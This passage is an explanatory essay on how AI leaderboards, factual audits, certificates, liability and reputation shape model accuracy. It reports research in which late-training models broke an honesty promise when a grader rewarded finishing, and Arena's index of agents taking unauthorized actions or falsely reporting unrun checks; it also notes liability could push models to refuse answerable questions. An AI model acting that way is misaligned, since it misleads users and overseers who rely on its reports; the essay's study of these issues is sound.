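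Researchers made two copies of each model snapshot from a training run and trained the copies on invented documents with opposite claims. One copy might learn that the grader rewards one way of writing a loop while users prefer another, and the other copy would learn the reverse. Both copies then got the same programming tasks. If each wrote the kind of loop its documents linked to the grader, the supposed reward was driving the choice. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later snapshots favored the grader's supposed preference more than earlier ones did. When the documents described a conflict between users' and developers' preferences, with no grader involved, the results changed much less over the run.

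Another test set the grader against OpenAI's leadership. The model had promised a supervisor to be honest, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Snapshot | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so in the late snapshot honest behaviour depended heavily on whether honesty seemed to earn reward. The trend was weaker in some tests, no voters took part, and a released model would also have had safety training. But developers can build a grader from people's preferences, and a model that learned to optimise for that grader in the same way might write whatever voters tend to approve, even when it could give a more accurate answer. No known study has run this test with a grader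 built from leaderboard votes.

### Accuracy in the same years

Meta clearly tuned a model for votes, and several developers could have used private tests to select models that would win them. This does not show that leaderboards made AI models less accurate overall. If every developer had been chasing the same votes, the leading models should have grown more alike in their visible traits. Findeis and colleagues compared successive Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini models over about a year and found no general convergence. The families became more similar in how much they complimented users, but still differed noticeably in their use of bold and italics.

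Accuracy on at least one factuality benchmark rose while Arena was highly influential. When OpenAI launched GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it reported that the model answered 62.5% of SimpleQA questions correctly without web search, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o. Web search raised scores further, to about 90% for the models on Search Arena.

Competing for votes could have made models less accurate than they would otherwise be, even though accuracy has risen, because larger models and search tools could have masked the loss. Nobody knows how accurate the same models would have been if developers had ignored votes. To test this properly, researchers would need to train pairs of similar models, optimizing only one of each pair for votes, and compare how often they state falsehoods in ordinary answers.

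The ranking of GPT-4.5 suggests that the reward for accuracy came from somewhere other than the leaderboard. On a leaderboard that Willison reproduced in April 2025, GPT-4.5 had 1,398 points and a recently updated version of GPT-4o had 1,407. OpenAI's accuracy figure is for an earlier GPT-4o, and the update may have improved its factual recall. Unless that improvement was large, GPT-4.5 recalled facts far more accurately than the updated GPT-4o but still did not score higher.

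## Ways to let voters check accuracy

A leaderboard operator who wants factual recall to count for more than it did for GPT-4.5 can either make answers easier for voters to check, so that more votes depend on accuracy, or measure accuracy directly, without votes. Markets for credence goods offer some experience with the first approach.

### Second opinions

A car owner who doubts a mechanic can ask another one. Wolinsky (1993), in *Competition in a Market for Informed Experts' Services*, examined how customers who collect several opinions can discipline experts. In the garage example, at prices of 4 and 9, the mechanic earns 2 points on the cheap repair and 3 on an engine. Suppose a share $x$ of the owners who hear that they need an engine go elsewhere and don't come back. A false diagnosis of a major fault then earns $3(1-x)$ on average, and the mechanic does better by being honest if

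$$3(1-x) < 2$$

which means that more than a third of these owners must leave.

Second opinions can't remove fraud completely, because they cost something. Suppose a second diagnosis costs 1 point, and an owner who was told "engine" saves 5 points if a second, honest mechanic finds a minor fault. A second opinion is then worth getting only if more than one in five engine recommendations is false. If fraud falls below that level, owners stop asking, and cheating becomes profitable again. In a more recent model, from *Search and Competition in Expert Markets* (2026), experts may still overstate problems even though some customers can search for free.

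Wolinsky also found that experts may specialise in different levels of service. A garage that does only cheap repairs has no reason to invent a major fault, since it couldn't charge for fixing it. However, owners whose cars do have a major fault then pay for two diagnoses.

Every leaderboard battle gives the voter a free second opinion, but it is less useful than one from a garage. A car owner with two diagnoses can try the cheaper repair first, and if the car starts, the mechanic who recommended a new engine was wrong. A voter who sees two different dates for the same treaty can't test either one this way. The site could show a third answer from a model outside the battle. If the question has only two possible answers and the third model is right 80% of the time, a voter who always sides with it will pick the correct answer in 80% of disagreements. The real figure would probably be lower,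 because questions that divide two good models are harder than most, and models trained on the same web pages tend to repeat the same errors.

### Separating diagnosis from treatment

An inspector who sells no repairs gains nothing by recommending a new engine. Getting the diagnosis from such an inspector prevents overtreatment and overcharging, because an owner who knows that the fault is minor will refuse to pay for more. It doesn't prevent undertreatment, since an owner who knows that the fault is major may still be charged for the expensive repair, get the cheap one, and find out only when the car fails. To prevent that, the owner must also be able to order a particular repair and verify that the mechanic did it. Verifiability alone did little in the 2011 experiment, where customers could see which treatment they got but had no diagnosis with which to demand a different one.

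Separating diagnosis from repair duplicates some work, since a mechanic who has opened the engine to find the fault could fix it on the spot. The inspector also needs a reason to look carefully. *Second Opinions and Price Competition* (Pesendorfer and Wolinsky, 2003) models experts whose diagnoses take effort that customers can't observe. When customers gather several opinions and compare prices, price competition weakens the experts' incentive to make that effort, and the outcome is worse than the best one possible when effort is hidden.

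Arena already separates diagnosis from treatment in one small way. According to Arena, a classifier decides whether a prompt probably needs web access and, if so, sends it to Search Arena, so the models that answer don't make that decision. Arena's router, Max, goes further by choosing a model for each prompt. But Arena built Max on more than 5 million votes, so its choices may well reflect the voters' oversights.

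### Time and attention checks

A site can also discard the votes of people who did not read the answers. *RSI Arena* did this in October 2026, in blind votes on models that ten AI agents had trained. People voted online and at a machine-learning conference in San Francisco. The researchers counted a vote only if the voter had had time to read both answers, and they dropped every vote from any browser whose votes mostly failed this test. They also removed votes they considered noisy. This left 1,291 of the 1,685 votes (77%).

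Some battles were traps in which one answer was off-topic, and voters passed 100 of the 102. This suggests that few votes came from bots or random clicking, but voters who can spot an off-topic answer may still miss a wrong date.

The filter can raise the checking rate only by discarding votes from people who don't check the facts. If one vote in ten comes from someone who checks, and all the discarded votes come from people who don't, the checking rate rises from 10% to 13%. In the example with two kinds of voter, the less accurate model's share of the votes then falls from 55.6% to 54.2%, so it still wins.

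The voters who passed these checks still liked long answers and lists. The longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of list items was associated with 34% higher odds of winning (margin of error 13% to 62%), compared with 3% in Arena's 2024 estimate. Because the margin is wide and the two estimates cover different models, careful voters may not care more about lists than other people do, but there is no sign that they care less.

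In a second stage, each agent received the votes on its own model and had three more days to improve it. With style controlled, eight of the ten models closed some of their gap to a reference model from the chip maker NVIDIA. Changes in votes showed no clear relation to changes on benchmarks (correlation −0.19), though ten models are too few to rule out a moderate one. The model that gained most, 172 points, lengthened its median answer from 61 tokens to 508. Sixty-one tokens is only about 45 words, so the longer answers may well have been more useful. A reading-time check does not show whether they were also more accurate.

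Stricter rules would discard many votes. On MedArena, only about one in ten clinician votes took long enough for someone to read both answers at an ordinary speed. A minimum reading time also tends to remove more votes on long answers than on short ones, which changes the mix of questions used for the ranking.

### Answers that voters can try out

Checking an answer takes much less effort when it either works or doesn't. Code Arena began with web-page prototypes, and in July 2026 Arena extended it to complete applications with databases, user accounts and deployment. A voter can create an account, save an entry, reload the page and see whether the entry is still there. A minute of such testing is enough to find many of the application's faults.

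Software can do some of this testing too. In November 2026 Arena reported on AI agents that judge an application by clicking through it as a person would. When developers trained a model with these test results as the only reward, it gained 50 Arena points, which corresponds to winning 57% of votes against its earlier self. This fits the prediction that votes follow correctness more closely where errors are easy to see. The support is only indirect, since the agents may also reward a clear layout.

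Running a program doesn't reveal all its faults. For example, an application that stores passwords in plain text behaves the same as one that encrypts them until someone steals the database.

### Fact-checks beside the answers

For questions about history or tax law, where voters can't test an answer by running it, a site could show them a fact-check of each answer written by another AI model. Whether this helps depends on how often the fact-check is right and how many voters follow it.

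In the example with two kinds of voter, model A has better style, model B is more accurate, and one voter in ten checks the facts unaided. Suppose half of the other voters treat the fact-check as if it were their own. The table shows how this changes A's share of the votes.

| How often the fact-check favours the more accurate answer | A's share of votes |
|---|---|
| No fact-check shown | 55.6% |
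| 90% | 39.5% |
| 60% | 49.7% |
| 40% | 56.4% |
| 20% | 63.1% |

Even a mediocre fact-check removes A's lead, but one that is usually wrong about this pair of models makes the ranking worse than no fact-check. That could happen if the checker makes the same mistakes as A, perhaps because the same developer trained both. In September 2026 Arena reported that language models acting as judges pick their own responses 70% more often than people do. A fact-checker should therefore not come from the developer of either model in the battle.

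In an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, long explanations raised readers' trust in a model's answers but not their ability to spot wrong ones. Fact-checks shown to voters could have the same effect. The explanations defended the model's own answer, so a critic that looks for mistakes might do better, but a reader who can't judge the answer may not be able to judge the criticism either. Voters may then favour an answer for having a fact-check, whether or not the fact-check is sound, as they favoured answers with irrelevant citations on Search Arena. If developers could attach their own fact-checks, the easiest way to gain votes would be to attach favourable ones.

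A leaderboard could test all this by showing fact-checks in a random half of its battles. Some of those battles should contain planted errors, and some of the fact-checks should be deliberately wrong. Otherwise, gains in voters' accuracy from correct fact-checks could hide losses from wrong ones.

### Scoring right, wrong and declined answers

A factuality benchmark avoids these problems because nobody votes. It uses questions with known answers and sorts each reply into right, wrong or declined (an "I don't know" reply). The ranking depends on how the benchmark scores these three outcomes.

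| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Right minus wrong | Guessed when it did not get the answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold model | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 20 | 100% |
| Cautious model | 55 | 10 | 35 | 55% | 45 | 22% |

The bold model wins on accuracy, and the cautious one wins on both of the other measures. Plain accuracy treats a wrong answer and a declined one alike, so it rewards guessing. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a declined one earns nothing and a wrong one costs $k$ points. A guess with a chance $p$ of being right earns $p - k(1-p)$ on average, which is more than nothing only if

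$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

With no penalty for wrong answers, a model should always guess. With a penalty of 1, it should guess when it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of 3, when it is more than 75% sure. A higher penalty suits questions about drug doses better than film trivia.

The FACTS score from Google DeepMind (2025) averages a model's accuracy across four tests. In one, models answer trivia-style questions without web search or other tools. Each test has public questions and private ones, which the data-science site Kaggle withholds. Developers can't train a model on the private questions, so the score avoids much of the suspicion that surrounded the medical benchmarks in the OpenEvidence dispute.

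Benchmarks that need a judge can reproduce voters' tastes. In *RSI Arena*, models' scores on WildBench, where a language model grades chat answers, correlated with the votes at 0.95. But the model with the best score on AIME, a mathematics competition, came eighth of ten in the votes. A test that follows votes as closely as WildBench is an inexpensive substitute for them, but it may also miss the errors that voters miss.

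A benchmark's main limitation is that someone must already know the answers. Benchmarks therefore work much better for questions about treaty dates than for questions about a dispute with a landlord, where the right advice depends on the lease and local law, and experts may disagree.

### Arena's audit of factual claims

Arena now also checks the facts in answers to its visitors' own questions. Since July 2026 its text and search leaderboards have offered a ranking that combines votes with a factual audit. Arena samples battles, splits each answer into separate claims, and keeps those that a web search could settle, such as "the president is 82 years old" but not "the president is doing a good job". AI search agents then estimate the probability that each claim is true, and Arena corrects these estimates using a set of claims with verified labels.

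The answer whose claims have the higher average probability wins the audit. If the averages are $\bar{p}_A$ and $\bar{p}_B$, the result is

$$y = S\left(\frac{\bar{p}_A - \bar{p}_B}{T}\right)$$

where $S$ is the logistic function and $T$ is a constant that makes the audit results vary as much as the votes do. A result of 1 is a clear win for A, and 0.5 is a tie. Arena then fits one set of Bradley-Terry scores to the votes and the audits together, with a weight of 25% on the audits.

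Giving the audit a quarter of the weight can reverse a ranking. In the voting example, A won 55.6% of the votes. If the audit measured A's whole disadvantage in accuracy, A would average about 12% there. The combined figure would be 0.75 × 0.556 + 0.25 × 0.119, or 44.7%, which turns A's 39-point rating lead into a 37-point deficit. This works even if voters check no more often than before and never read or trust the audit.

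Arena has audited more than 2 million claims from roughly 170,000 battles. On the text leaderboard, 87% of claims were true, and an answer made five claims on average. If errors were independent, an answer with five claims would have a 50% chance of having no errors. Errors probably cluster in harder questions, so the real chance is likely higher, but false claims are still common enough to matter. Legal and government questions had the lowest share of true claims, though fields differed only slightly.

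The audit also gives the broadest evidence so far on whether votes follow accuracy. Arena found only a weak positive correlation between models' scores from votes and their scores from audits. As the weight on facts rose, most of the models that voters liked best lost points. Scores for Claude and Gemini models fell or stayed level, while those for GPT and Grok models rose or stayed level. Scores from votes had risen over time for nearly every developer's models, but only OpenAI's models had also become steadily more factual. AI agents did the checking, so their errors could weaken the correlation. Also, 24% of text battles contained no claim that web search could settle.

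Under Arena's rules, a model could avoid ever losing an audit by never stating a fact. If only one answer makes checkable claims, the audit is a tie when they are mostly true, and that answer loses when they are mostly false. The votes are supposed to prevent this, since people don't like empty answers. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) gives the same reason for not raising the audit's weight to 100%, and adds that the audit is more pedantic than most people would be.

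Averaging also lets developers raise an answer's score by adding trivial claims. An answer with one true claim and one false claim has an average of about 50%. Adding eight true but trivial claims raises the average to 90%, although the false claim is still there. The average also gives a wrong dose the same weight as a wrong year of publication. Developers have little reason to exploit any of this yet, because visitors see the combined ranking only if they switch it on.

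### What an agent actually did

Many people now give AI models whole jobs, such as building a website or researching a market. Arena's Agent Mode, which opened in June 2026, assigns each session to a randomly chosen model, which plans the work and uses tools such as web search and a command line. Because there is no second answer to compare, Arena (2026) measures what happens during the session and reports how far each model differs from the average one. For example, if three models complete 80%, 70% and 60% of their tasks, their scores are +10, 0 and −10 percentage points. Random assignment prevents any model from getting mostly easy jobs, a protection that the clinicians' ratings from the Swiss study lacked.

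The first version used five signals. Users could mark a task as a success or a failure, and Arena counted their final verdict. It also compared users' praise with their complaints, checked whether corrections worked, measured how quickly a model recovered from a failed command, and recorded "tool hallucinations", in which a model tried to use a tool that did not exist. The index that replaced this version in November has four signals and no longer includes tool hallucinations.

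Measuring performance without votes still depends on somebody's judgement about what to count, and two of Arena's early signals rewarded the wrong thing. The score for recovery covered only sessions in which a command had failed, so a model that made no mistakes earned no credit. The score for corrections gave a model more chances to pass if it made more errors. Arena changed both scores in the autumn of 2026, and an AI judge now decides whether a failed command was the model's fault.

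The Alignment Index, from 8 October 2026, is closer to a test of honesty. Arena (2026) defines three failures:

- Unauthorized action means going beyond what the user asked for or allowed, such as deleting files without permission.
- False attribution means crediting the user with something that the evidence contradicts, for example an instruction they never gave.
- Deceptive completion means reporting a task as complete when it isn't.

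The first edition compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions. Arena found that newer generations did better, with GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest scorers. It also found that even leading models sometimes reported checks they had not run. Voters can catch these false reports by reading the record of an agent's commands, but not from the final answer alone, so the record provides what the garage model calls verifiability.

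The record can show that an agent opened the tax authority's website, but not that it applied the right rule to the user's case. The signal for completed tasks has the same weakness because it depends on the user's approval. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) covered more than a million sessions on 22 November 2026. Programmers who approve a task there have often seen the program run. Research and lookup made up about a tenth of all agent tasks in one week that Arena analysed. A user who approves a market report may be no more able to check its figures than a voter is to check two essays on tax law.

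## Certification, liability and reputation

A manager who can't check the figures in a market report can still ask whether an inspector has tested the model that wrote it. One inspection can serve everyone who uses a model, whereas a voter has to check each answer separately. But a developer gains from a good inspection result only if enough users understand and act on it.

### What a certificate is worth to a developer

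The model of two competing firms by Zhang and colleagues can show how many users are enough. As before, everyone notices the accurate model's delay, $\ell$, but only a share $\lambda$ of users give it credit for its extra reliability, $v$. Here these are the users who understand the certificate. The accurate model also costs $c$ more per user to run, and $t$ measures how strongly habit ties users to one firm or the other. If one firm offers the accurate model and the other a basic one, the accurate firm's profit is

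$$\frac{(3t + \lambda v - \ell - c)^2}{18t}$$

before the fixed cost of developing the model and the cost of certifying it. If both firms stay with the basic model, each earns $t/2$.

Suppose $t$ and $v$ are both 1, and the delay and the extra running cost are 0.1 each. Staying basic then earns 0.5.

| Users who understand the certificate | Accurate firm's price | Its market share | Its profit |
|---|---|---|---|
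| 10% | 1.07 | 48% | 0.467 |
| 20% | 1.10 | 50% | 0.500 |
| 50% | 1.20 | 55% | 0.605 |
| 80% | 1.30 | 60% | 0.720 |

If only 10% of users understand the certificate, switching to the more accurate model lowers the firm's profit by 0.033. The switch would still benefit society by about 0.39 per user, because people who ignore the certificate also get fewer wrong answers. If both firms switched, each would earn 0.5 again and users would be 0.8 better off. But either firm could then raise its profit to 0.534 by going back to the basic model. Zhang and colleagues call this a quality trap.

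A regulator could end the trap by banning the basic model. In the example, a ban is worthwhile if developing the accurate model costs each firm less than 0.4. Zhang and colleagues think such minimum standards suit medicine and legal compliance better than casual drafting, where a fast and cheap model may be good enough.

The share of users who understand a certificate is probably much easier to raise than the checking rate. Reading a grade takes a second, and its design affects how people respond. For *Digitizing Disclosure*, researchers worked with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco to post restaurants' hygiene scores online. Intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to the others. The researchers then added an alert to those restaurants' pages, and intentions fell by a further 9%, although the alert used the same cut-off as before.

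Zhang and colleagues assume that certificates are truthful. Real certifiers make mistakes and have interests of their own.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Los Angeles County had inspected restaurant kitchens for years without requiring restaurants to show diners the results. In November 1997 a television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens, and within two months inspectors were issuing grade cards for restaurants to display in their windows. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared inspections, tax records and hospital admissions before and after the change.

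Before the hygiene grade cards, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its inspection score. With the cards, restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than they would have with a B. The cards also raised inspection scores by about 5%. The increase could have come from cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors, so Jin and Leslie also looked at hospital admissions for food-borne illness and found that the cards had reduced them by 20%.

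Officials and commentators cited this last result in many debates about whether to grade restaurants, but it has not held up well. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) collected many more years of data and found that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California shortly before the cards arrived, so admissions were falling anyway. The original method detected almost the same "effect" in Southern Californian counties that had not introduced grades. In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion when comparing Los Angeles with California as a whole, but reported no significant difference between Los Angeles and the rest of Southern California.

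Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so there is still good evidence that customers respond to a simple grade for something they cannot see. It is less clear that the kitchens became cleaner, because the hospital data were the main evidence that inspectors were not grading leniently. Leniency is a real possibility, since the Transparency Policy Project reports that Ho's earlier research found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent inspectors in New York.

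Leslie warned against applying the lesson everywhere. According to Stanford GSB (2005), his business school, he thought health insurers with report cards might work towards the best grade even if its criteria were poorly chosen. An AI developer could do the same with a factuality benchmark, for instance by training a model on short trivia questions even though the model still misread leases.

### Who pays the auditor

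Los Angeles employs its own inspectors, but in many markets the inspected firm chooses and pays the inspector. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a test of an alternative in Gujarat, India. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. Auditors and factory managers said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than the cost of taking the readings.

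The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. Half kept the existing system. For the other half, the researchers and the regulator made four changes:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the work.
- They sent a technical agency to repeat a random 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, they tied auditors' pay to how well their readings matched the repeated ones.

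Under the existing system, auditors falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit in 29% of audits, often just within it. The changes cut such false reports by 80%. The same auditors reported more honestly on factories in the new system than on those in the old one, so better auditors cannot explain the improvement. Factories in the new system, especially the dirtiest ones, also reduced their pollution.

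The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. But formal rules were clearly not enough, since the old system already required auditors to renew their certification every two years, limited them to three years in a row with the same factory, and threatened to strike off anyone who cheated.

Credit ratings have a similar problem, because the companies that issue bonds usually pay the agencies that rate them. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. In 2008 New York's attorney general got rating agencies to agree to charge for their reviews up front, so that an agency would earn a fee even if the issuer chose another agency for the rating.

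It can still make sense for the seller to pay. Stahl and Strausz (2017) point out that when sellers can buy certificates, buyers can infer that a seller without one probably offers low quality, whereas they can infer nothing from a missing certificate if they have to order the inspection themselves. This argument holds only if the certifier is honest and buyers notice when a certificate is missing. The Gujarat results suggest that an inspector's honesty depends less on who pays than on whether the inspected firm can choose, underpay or dismiss the inspector.

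### Why an honest certifier may reveal little

A certifier can tell the truth and still leave buyers poorly informed. *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows that, under certain conditions, a certifier with no competitors earns the most by revealing only whether a product meets a minimum standard.

A simplified case shows why. Suppose quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth. If the certifier publishes each client's exact quality, its most profitable fee is 0.25. Only the better half of sellers pay it, so the certifier collects an average of 0.125 per seller. Now suppose the certifier publishes only a list of its clients, and buyers assume the worst about any seller who is missing. Every seller then wants to be on the list. The average listed product is worth 0.5, and the certifier can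 charge almost that much. It collects almost four times as much money as before, even though the list tells buyers nothing about which products are better.

Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. Another limit on his result is that it assumes quality is fixed. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) notes that when producers can choose their quality, a certifier has to reveal something to give them a reason to invest. AI developers choose how accurate to make their models, so a certifier of AI would probably not do best by revealing nothing.

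Certifiers often withhold details. *Coarse Grades* cites Underwriters Laboratory, an American product tester that awards a pass label and usually keeps the exact results confidential. The voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance meets a standard, while the label US law requires on large appliances gives their exact energy use. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* finds that when sellers choose what information to provide, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate.

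A pass mark for factual accuracy could easily fail to distinguish between models. The ten models compared on Search Arena all scored between 89% and 93% on short factual questions, so all ten would have earned a badge for scoring above 85%. But more people will understand a badge than a table of error rates by subject. A letter grade linked to the full results would serve both readers who want a simple rating and those who want the details.

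### Arena's customers

In September 2025 Arena began selling AI Evaluations, which analyses how its visitors respond to a customer's models, to customers that include the developers it ranks. Arena's *$100M in eight months* announced that annualised revenue had passed $100 million. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this income depends on usage and is not recurring. *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), reports that the annual rate had been $30 million in January and that investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October. Lightspeed, which has also invested in Anthropic, and Khosla Ventures, which has also invested in OpenAI, led the October investment.

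Design Arena, another site where users compare AI models, has the same business model as Arena. Sacra's *Design Arena* estimates that the site's revenue reached $60 million a year in July 2026, mostly from the leading AI laboratories.

When the service started, LMArena promised in *New Product* that paying would bring no preferential treatment, that the public leaderboard would stay free, and that it would evaluate all released models by the same method regardless of commercial interest. Some of Arena's rules make that promise easier to check. The April 2026 version of its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) states that the ranking code is public and that at least a fifth of battles will be between publicly available models only. Once Arena starts testing a released model, nobody can stop the test, and Arena publishes the score whatever it is.

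Arena also has a commercial reason to be fair. Sacra, which analyses private companies for investors, argues that Arena's paid service would lose value if laboratories came to think they could buy rankings. Unlike a Gujarat auditor, Arena bases its scores on the public's votes, which a developer cannot change by paying Arena.

Arena does, however, decide how to turn votes into a ranking. It chooses how often each model appears, which measures of style to adjust for and whether the factual audit counts by default. Counting the audit by default would lower the scores of most of the models that voters like best. That would displease some large customers, who could spend less the following month. There may be good reasons for leaving it off, such as errors by the AI agents that do the checking. But outsiders can't tell whether commercial considerations influenced the decision, so Arena would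 face the same suspicion even if they didn't.

Competition among customers gives some protection, because a rule that favours one developer hurts its rivals, but not where all the large customers want the same thing. For example, they all benefit from being able to test unreleased versions in private and withdraw the weak ones. Because the tests are secret, the public cannot see which results are missing and so cannot draw the inference that Stahl and Strausz describe. When Vals AI, an independent tester, compared legal AI tools in February 2025, it also let LexisNexis withdraw, but disclosed the withdrawal in its published report.

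### Who tests AI models for accuracy

Several of the best-known accuracy tests come from companies whose own models are tested on them. OpenAI created SimpleQA and paid for HealthBench, in which a language model grades responses to 5,000 health conversations using criteria written by 262 physicians. Such criteria, or rubrics, let a test cover questions with no single right answer, and a developer can't change the physicians' criteria after seeing a bad result. But the developer still chooses which questions to include and how much each criterion counts. Google DeepMind's FACTS tests keep some questions private, though Google also owns Kaggle, which holds them.

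Independent organisations often depend on developers' money too. Epoch AI, a research institute, wrote the difficult mathematics benchmark FrontierMath with funding from OpenAI, which had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on the test, and later said it should have been more open about the arrangement. Scale AI runs leaderboards based on both expert evaluation and votes. Maureen Zhang (2025) reports in *LMArena* that Meta, which also develops AI models, bought 49% of Scale AI in June 2025.

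Buyers pay for some tests themselves. In a 2024 Scale AI survey cited by Maureen Zhang, 72% of companies developing AI systems ran internal evaluations. A hospital that tests a model on its own cases has a strong reason to be strict, but it usually doesn't share the results, so the next hospital has to repeat the work. Taxpayers fund Britain's AI Security Institute, which mainly studies dangerous capabilities and security rather than everyday factual errors. Arena's Alignment Index, which looks for false reports in the records of AI agents, is closer to a certificate of honesty, but it is funded by the same business as the rest of Arena.

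There are also proposals for formal third-party audits. California's Senate Bill 813, introduced in 2025, proposed that the state license private organisations to certify AI models, and that developers of certified models get some protection in lawsuits. Zhang and colleagues recommend a similar combination of certification and legal protection, known as a safe harbour. A safe harbour would reward developers for passing an audit even if few users understood the certificate. But by making the certificate more valuable to developers, it would also give them more reason to shop for an easy certifier if the law let them choose one.

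The reforms from Gujarat would be fairly cheap to copy. Suppose an independent body took 1,000 factual claims from each of 20 leading models and assigned them at random to human checkers. If 87% of a model's claims were true, as on Arena's text leaderboard, the margin of error would be about 2 percentage points. At half an hour per claim and $100 an hour, the work would take 10,000 hours and cost $1 million, or about 1% of Arena's annual revenue. Developers could pay equal shares into a common fund without choosing the checkers. The checkers could still miss errors, as clinicians may when they rate medical answers, and claims about a private lease or an unusual illness would often take much longer than half an hour to check.

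### Liability

Liability depends even less on what users know. It worked best in the 2011 laboratory markets partly because the software enforced it, so customers did not have to notice a bad repair, prove it or sue anyone.

In Zhang and colleagues' model, liability makes the developer pay for errors, which has the same effect as reducing the extra cost of the accurate model. In the earlier case where only 10% of users understand the certificate, the accurate firm breaks even if its model saves it 0.1 per user in damages. If the errors it prevents would have cost each user 1 on average, the law has to make the developer pay for only a tenth of that harm. If 15% of users understand the certificate, a twentieth is enough.

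But making developers bear even a tenth of the harm is difficult if errors stay hidden. Suppose one harm in fifty leads to a successful claim. A developer that pays full compensation each time then pays for only 2% of the harm, and courts would have to award five times the actual loss to make accuracy profitable. Zhang and colleagues recommend liability where harm is large and traceable and users are poor at checking. Those conditions often conflict, because a user who cannot recognise an error is also unlikely to trace a loss back to it. Heavy liability can also keep small developers out of the market and lead models to refuse questions they could have answered usefully.

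### False answers in court

Early rulings on false AI answers fit this pattern. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger had asked the airline's chatbot about discounts for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot wrongly told him that he could claim the discount after buying his ticket. A tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages and rejected its argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The passenger could prove his loss because the airline had refused the refund and he had kept a screenshot. The case did not concern whoever built the chatbot's software.

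In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the host had been accused of embezzlement. The Georgia court ruled for OpenAI for several reasons, including that OpenAI warned users about errors and that the journalist had not believed the claim. The claim did little damage because the journalist could check it. If a reader had believed it, the host's case might have been stronger, but that reader might never have discovered that the claim was false.

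Courts have also penalised people for relying on AI. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Such penalties give professionals a strong reason to check answers but put much less direct pressure on developers.

In the European Union, a revised directive on product liability applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so an injured person need not prove that the maker was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the harm. It covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses such as overpaid tax. Its preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. The EU's highest court took the same view in 2021, in a woman's case against an Austrian newspaper that had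 mistakenly printed "hours" instead of "minutes" in its advice on how long to leave grated horseradish on the skin. It is uncertain how courts will classify a chatbot's wrong advice, which is information produced by software.

None of these rules easily applies to votes on a leaderboard. To claim damages, a person must normally have relied on a false answer and lost something, which is rarely true of voters. People who later choose a model by its rank may suffer a loss, but from a different answer than the ones voters judged, and they would struggle to show that a few thousand strangers' votes caused it. If courts punish false answers elsewhere, developers will have more reason to make their models accurate, but leaderboard rankings will still depend on what voters like.

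A leaderboard operator can create something like liability within its own rules by deducting points from a model when an audit finds a false claim. Arena's combined ranking does this in a mild form, and the penalty applies even if no user was harmed.

### Reputation

Even without certificates or lawsuits, users can stop using a model that has given them bad answers. In the laboratory, though, letting customers identify sellers attracted more customers but did not reduce undertreatment. A reputation for accuracy depends on the errors people notice, so unnoticed errors slow down learning about which models are accurate.

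Suppose model A is wrong 10% of the time and model B 5% of the time. A user who noticed every error would need to ask each model about 210 questions before the difference could be distinguished from chance. A user who noticed only one error in ten would see mistakes in 1% of A's answers and 0.5% of B's, and would need to ask each model about 2,300. At ten questions a day to each model, that would take more than seven months, by which time both developers may well have replaced their models.

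Users can learn faster by pooling their experience through reviews, word of mouth or a leaderboard, but pooling removes only the effects of chance. If model A is wrong 10% of the time and model B 5%, but A writes more confidently, so that users notice one in twenty of its errors and one in ten of B's, both will seem to be wrong 0.5% of the time, however many reviews are pooled. This could realistically happen, since confident wording seems to make errors harder to notice.

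Diners can judge a restaurant's hygiene only in part, but reputation still gives restaurants some incentive to keep clean. *Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene* (Jin and Leslie, 2009) found that belonging to a chain created such an incentive, and that the strength of reputational incentives also depended on the number of repeat customers in an area. Franchised branches, however, tended to rely on the chain's reputation while doing less to maintain it. Hygiene scores improved significantly once grade cards appeared, even though restaurants already had reputations to protect. A developer's new model likewise benefits from the reputation of earlier ones. Its users have fewer clues about quality than diners do, because an invented court case doesn't make them ill as contaminated food can.
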